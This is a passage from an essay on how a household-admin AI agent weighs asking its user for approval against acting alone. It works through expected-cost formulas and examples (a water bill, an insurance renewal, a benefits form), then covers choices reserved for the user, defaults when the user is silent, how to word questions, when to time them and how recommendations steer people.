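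Let *p* be the chance that the agent chooses wrongly and *L* the loss if it does. *c* is the loss from interrupting the user. *q* is the chance that they don't answer, and *r* is the chance that an answer is a reflex approval, a yes from someone who hasn't read the question. *D* is the loss if nothing happens because the agent is waiting.

| What the agent does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Acts alone | *pL* |
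| Asks, and acts if there is no answer | *c* + [*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*]*pL* |
| Asks, and waits if there is no answer | *c* + *qD* + (1 − *q*)*r* × *pL* |

In the second row, a mistake gets through if the user doesn't respond or approves by reflex. In the third row, a mistake gets through only if the user approves by reflex, and not responding results in a loss of *D* instead. Both rows assume that a user who reads the question always corrects the agent's mistake.

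Comparing the first two rows shows that a question is worth asking if *c* is less than (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)*pL*, which is the expected loss from a mistake multiplied by the chance that the user reads the question and answers it. If an interruption costs £2, half the questions go unanswered and 40% of the answers are reflex approvals, that chance is 0.3, so the agent should ask once the expected loss passes £6.67. The threshold is lower when waiting costs little, and falls to £2.50 if waiting costs nothing.

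If the user doesn't answer in time, the agent should act if *pL* is smaller than *D* and wait if it is larger. This default on silence doesn't depend on the burden of interrupting the user or on the chances of silence and reflex approval.

### A water bill, an insurance renewal and a benefits form

The next table applies these formulas to three invented cases, again with *c* = £2, *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.4. The lowest cost in each column is in bold.

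| | Water bill | Car insurance renewal | Benefits form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the agent is wrong (*p*) | 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Loss if it is wrong (*L*) | £30 | £150 | £3,000 |
| Loss if nothing happens (*D*) | £12 | £500 | £200 |
| Cost of acting alone | **£0.30** | £45 | £600 |
| Cost of asking, then acting on silence | £2.21 | **£33.50** | £422 |
| Cost of asking, then waiting | £8.06 | £261 | **£222** |

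The agent should pay the water bill and report it afterwards. Even a perfect answer from the user could save only 30p, which is less than the interruption costs. Requiring approval for every payment would cost about £8 here, mostly because half the requests would go unanswered and the bill would be paid late.

The agent should ask the user about the insurance renewal, because it has a 30% chance of picking a policy they wouldn't have wanted. If the user doesn't answer, the agent should renew anyway, because an unsuitable policy is much better than none.

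The agent should ask the user before sending the benefits form and wait for a reply. A wrong answer on the form could cost £3,000, perhaps in lost benefits or overpayments the user has to repay, while a late form costs £200. Sending the form without asking would cost about £380 more on average than asking and waiting.

Asking about the insurance is less clearly worthwhile than the table suggests. If people approved household requests as readily as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, *r* would be about 0.86 and the question would save only about £1. The benefits form would still have to wait in that case. The agent could also stop asking about the insurance if it learned the user's preferences well enough to choose wrongly less than about 4% of the time.

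Chasing a reply can make things worse. If repeated reminders cut non-replies about the benefits form from 50% to 25%, and the share of reflex approvals stayed the same, the expected cost of waiting would rise by £10 because more people would send a form they hadn't read. That figure doesn't count the extra interruptions. More reminders therefore don't make up for an unclear question. If clearer wording cut reflex approvals from 40% to 10%, the expected cost would fall by £90.

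An agent can measure some of these quantities for each user. It can easily count how often a user doesn't reply. Reflex approval is harder to measure, but response time is a useful clue. Most people need about 15 seconds to read 60 words, so a yes after two seconds probably came from somebody who hadn't read them. If a mistake would be serious, the agent should then ask again in different words.

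Estimating *p* is the hardest part, because it includes the chance that the agent misjudges what the user wants as well as the chance that it misreads the letter. The company could compare the agent's estimates with how often users later reverse its choices. If users reverse 30% of the choices the agent rated as 5% likely to be wrong, the agent should ask much more often.

### What the calculation leaves out

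Some choices belong to the user even if the agent would get them right. Say Joan's niece invites her to a wedding, and the agent is 99% confident that she will accept. Under the formula, the agent would probably accept for her, since *p* is tiny. But deciding whom to spend time with is part of living her own life.

Such choices need a separate list that the agent checks before it calculates anything. Joan's might include where she lives, her medical care, her family, her gifts to charity and anything she has to declare is true. Setting *L* very high for these choices isn't enough, because *pL* still shrinks towards zero as the agent's predictions improve, so a better agent would leave Joan fewer of her own decisions.

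Users should write these lists themselves, with help if they want it. Daniel may regard his choice of energy supplier as a matter of conscience, while Joan doesn't care as long as the heating works. If a company wrote one list for both of them, the agent would either bother Joan with a choice she doesn't care about or choose Daniel's supplier without asking him.

The formula also treats a pound as worth the same to everyone. A £30 mistake is a nuisance to someone with savings, but it can make the rent payment bounce for someone with £20 in the bank. The agent should estimate the loss from the user's actual balance and the bills due before payday. It should also count losses to other people, such as the sister who would lose her phone number.

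Even a careful answer can be wrong. Daniel's agent receives a forged invoice for £1,850 in his builder's name. If 2% of such invoices are forgeries, the expected loss is £37, so under the formula the agent should ask Daniel whether to pay. But he does owe his builder £1,850, so he could read every word and still say yes. Only a call to the builder would reveal the forgery, so the agent should verify the bank details that way before it asks Daniel anything.

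Finally, the calculation treats each question separately, although each added question makes the others less useful. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests grew. A low-value question on Monday may take Joan little effort but make her careless about the benefits form on Thursday. One remedy is to limit the agent to perhaps three questions a week, starting with those that save the most. In the table, asking about the benefits form saves £378 and asking about the insurance saves £11.50, so the agent would ask about the form first. The limit would need to exempt questions with urgent deadlines and those on Joan's own list.

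### When nobody answers

Many people in this group will often not answer, for the same reasons they left letters unopened. The agent needs a plan for getting no reply every time it asks a question.

When the user doesn't reply, the agent can act only if the user gave it permission earlier. That permission should let it keep something the user already has, such as car insurance, but not take on anything new. Otherwise a company could offer Joan a premium subscription in a message she never reads and treat her silence as an order.

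The right default can change as a deadline approaches. Waiting does little harm while the benefits form is due in three weeks. But if missing the deadline would end the benefit and cost the user £1,500, *D* becomes larger than the £600 expected loss from a mistake, and the formula's default changes to sending the form. That would be a poor outcome, because the form may depend on facts that only the user knows, and the agent would be making unchecked statements in their name.

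Often the agent can take a holding step, a small action that keeps the user's options open. It could ask the benefits office for two more weeks, which doesn't require saying anything about the user's income. It could ask Joan's landlord for a few more days before she replies about the lease. These requests can fail, and some offices won't discuss a case with anyone but the claimant, so the agent should ask well before the deadline.

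British customers can normally cancel a renewed insurance policy within 14 days, although the insurer may charge for the days of cover they have used. If an agent renews a policy because the user didn't reply, it should therefore ask again the next day, while cancelling still costs little.

If the person doesn't answer a serious question, the agent can try another way of reaching them, such as phoning instead of messaging, and then contact a supporter. Joan's brother Alan could ring her, as he would about an unopened letter, without knowing what the question is.

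Suppose a call from Alan costs £5 of his time and gets a considered answer in 70% of the cases where Joan would otherwise have stayed silent. For the benefits form, the expected cost falls from £222 to about £155. But if the agent calls Alan about every unanswered question, he will start ignoring it too, or will tell Joan to say yes just to stop the calls. The agent should contact him only about the few questions where silence would do real harm.

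Users without a supporter could name an advice service, if one will accept the role. Otherwise the agent has to rely more on holding steps, and on asking early enough that the user still has time to decide after several bad days.

### Wording the question

A message about Daniel's car insurance might read: "Your car insurance ends on Friday 11 December. Renewing costs £412. A similar policy costs £365, but you would pay £100 more towards any claim. If I don't hear from you by 6 p.m. on Thursday, I'll renew the one you have." Three buttons below the message would let him renew, switch or see other policies.

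The agent asks Daniel for one decision in the message. If it also asked about breakdown cover and paying monthly, he might put off all three decisions because he was unsure about one. It can ask about breakdown cover once he has chosen a policy.

It also uses "pay £100 more towards any claim" where an insurer would write about the "excess". It includes everything Daniel needs, so he doesn't have to remember last year's policy or look for a letter. W3C recommends laying out options side by side for people who can't hold many items in mind. Its example is a table of two hotels with the total cost of each, whether it includes breakfast, and what the guest would pay to cancel. W3C also says people need to know what information a task will require before they start it, and that special offers shouldn't use up the energy they have for it.

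The last sentence of the message to Daniel states the default and when it will take effect. Without it, he might assume that ignoring the message leaves everything as it was, or that the agent will keep asking. Stating the default also gives him a reason not to answer, since he knows the insurance will renew anyway. That is fine for a policy he would tolerate, but it is another reason the benefits form should have a different default.

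A short list of options is easier to handle than a long one, but an agent shouldn't hide any option that might matter to the user. It can often make the choice easier without hiding anything by first asking about the fact that most affects the decision. Whether a monthly tenancy is worth an extra £30 a month to Joan depends largely on whether she might move. She can answer "Do you think you might move in the next year?" more easily than she can compare two contracts, and the agent can use her answer to decide which terms to explain first. It should still show her the other option, because she may change her mind when she sees the price.

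A yes-or-no button is a bad way to confirm something important, because a reflex approval looks the same as a considered one. W3C suggests having people demonstrate that they understand what they are agreeing to. On the benefits form, the agent could leave the hours blank and ask Joan how many she worked last week, which she can't answer by reflex. The extra effort would be pointless for a water bill and might put her off answering at all, so the agent should ask such questions only when a careless yes could do serious harm.

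### Choosing the moment

Even a clear question can arrive when the person isn't able to answer it. Owen's medication leaves him drowsy until noon, so a message sent at 8 a.m. will probably be far down his screen by the time he can think about it. Horvitz's calendar program dealt with a simpler version of this problem by waiting to offer help until the user had probably finished reading an email.

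*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) tested the timing of help with 32 people who answered factual survey questions, such as how a turbocharger works. A model adapted to each person used their skin's electrical activity and mouse movements to predict when they needed an explanation. In one condition, the system offered help when these signals suggested difficulty. In the others, it adjusted its timing the wrong way or at random.

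Help at the right moments raised accuracy from 41% to 62%. The share of moments when people needed help but the system missed it fell from 50.9% to 22.9%. In earlier surveys the researchers cite, often fewer than 10% of respondents used optional explanations, which suggests that many people who need help won't get it if they have to ask.

The experiment studied explanations given during a task, not requests for approval that arrive while someone is cooking. Its participants also agreed to wear sensors for a short session, whereas an agent that monitored Daniel's skin all day to find a good moment to ask about the gas bill would be far too intrusive. Still, the result supports adapting the timing to each person, which an agent can do with much less information.

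The agent could start by asking users when they prefer to deal with decisions, then track when they actually reply. If moving the insurance question from morning to early evening cut the chance of no reply from 50% to 30%, the expected cost would fall from £33.50 to about £28, with no extra messages. Users should be able to see and change the times the agent has learned. Some people's good hours vary too much for any schedule, and they may do better with a "not now" button that brings the question back the next day.

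Routine reports don't need careful timing, so the agent can put paid bills, new appointments and filed letters into a weekly digest, which interrupts the user once instead of ten times. It shouldn't put decisions there, because an urgent question can end up ninth in a list of fourteen items, as the one about Daniel's expired card did. A user who is asked for ten approvals at once may also give them all without thinking.

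An agent could instead keep a regular time for decisions, say Tuesday and Friday at seven, and show one question at a time until the user wants to stop. This would suit people who like a routine and save them from starting a separate task for every question. Anything due before the next session would still need its own message.

### When the agent recommends an answer

Someone who approves by reflex will nearly always press the most prominent button, which is the one for the option the agent recommends. In the insurance example, a fifth of users would accept the recommended policy without reading the message. The agent should therefore recommend an option only when it has good reason to think that option is right.

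An agent should recommend the option it thinks the person would choose, but if they don't answer, it should default to something they could accept even if that guess is wrong. For example, Joan's agent might recommend that she offer her landlord £40 more a month instead of £60. If she doesn't answer, the agent should ask the landlord for more time rather than start negotiating for her, since asking for time commits her to nothing.

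For choices on Joan's own list, the agent should make a recommendation only if she asks for one. It can still draft two equally warm replies to the wedding invitation, one accepting and one declining, and let her choose between them with buttons of the same size. If she asks what it thinks, it should answer. It could say that she has enjoyed seeing this niece before and that the train takes four hours.

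Steering people towards a better option doesn't always make them better off. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues found that hiding the minimum-payment option didn't lower cardholders' debts. So a company that counts how many users accept its agent's recommendations would learn very little about whether the recommendations were good.

A company would learn more by varying which option the agent recommends. Suppose it shows two similarly priced energy tariffs to 1,000 users who have agreed to take part in tests, recommending the first to half of them and the second to the rest. If 80% choose the first tariff when the agent recommends it, but only 40% do when it recommends the other, then about 40% of users are choosing whatever the agent recommends. The agent is in effect deciding for those users, so it should ask them a question they have to answer in their own words, or ask whether they would rather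 leave energy tariffs to the agent altogether.
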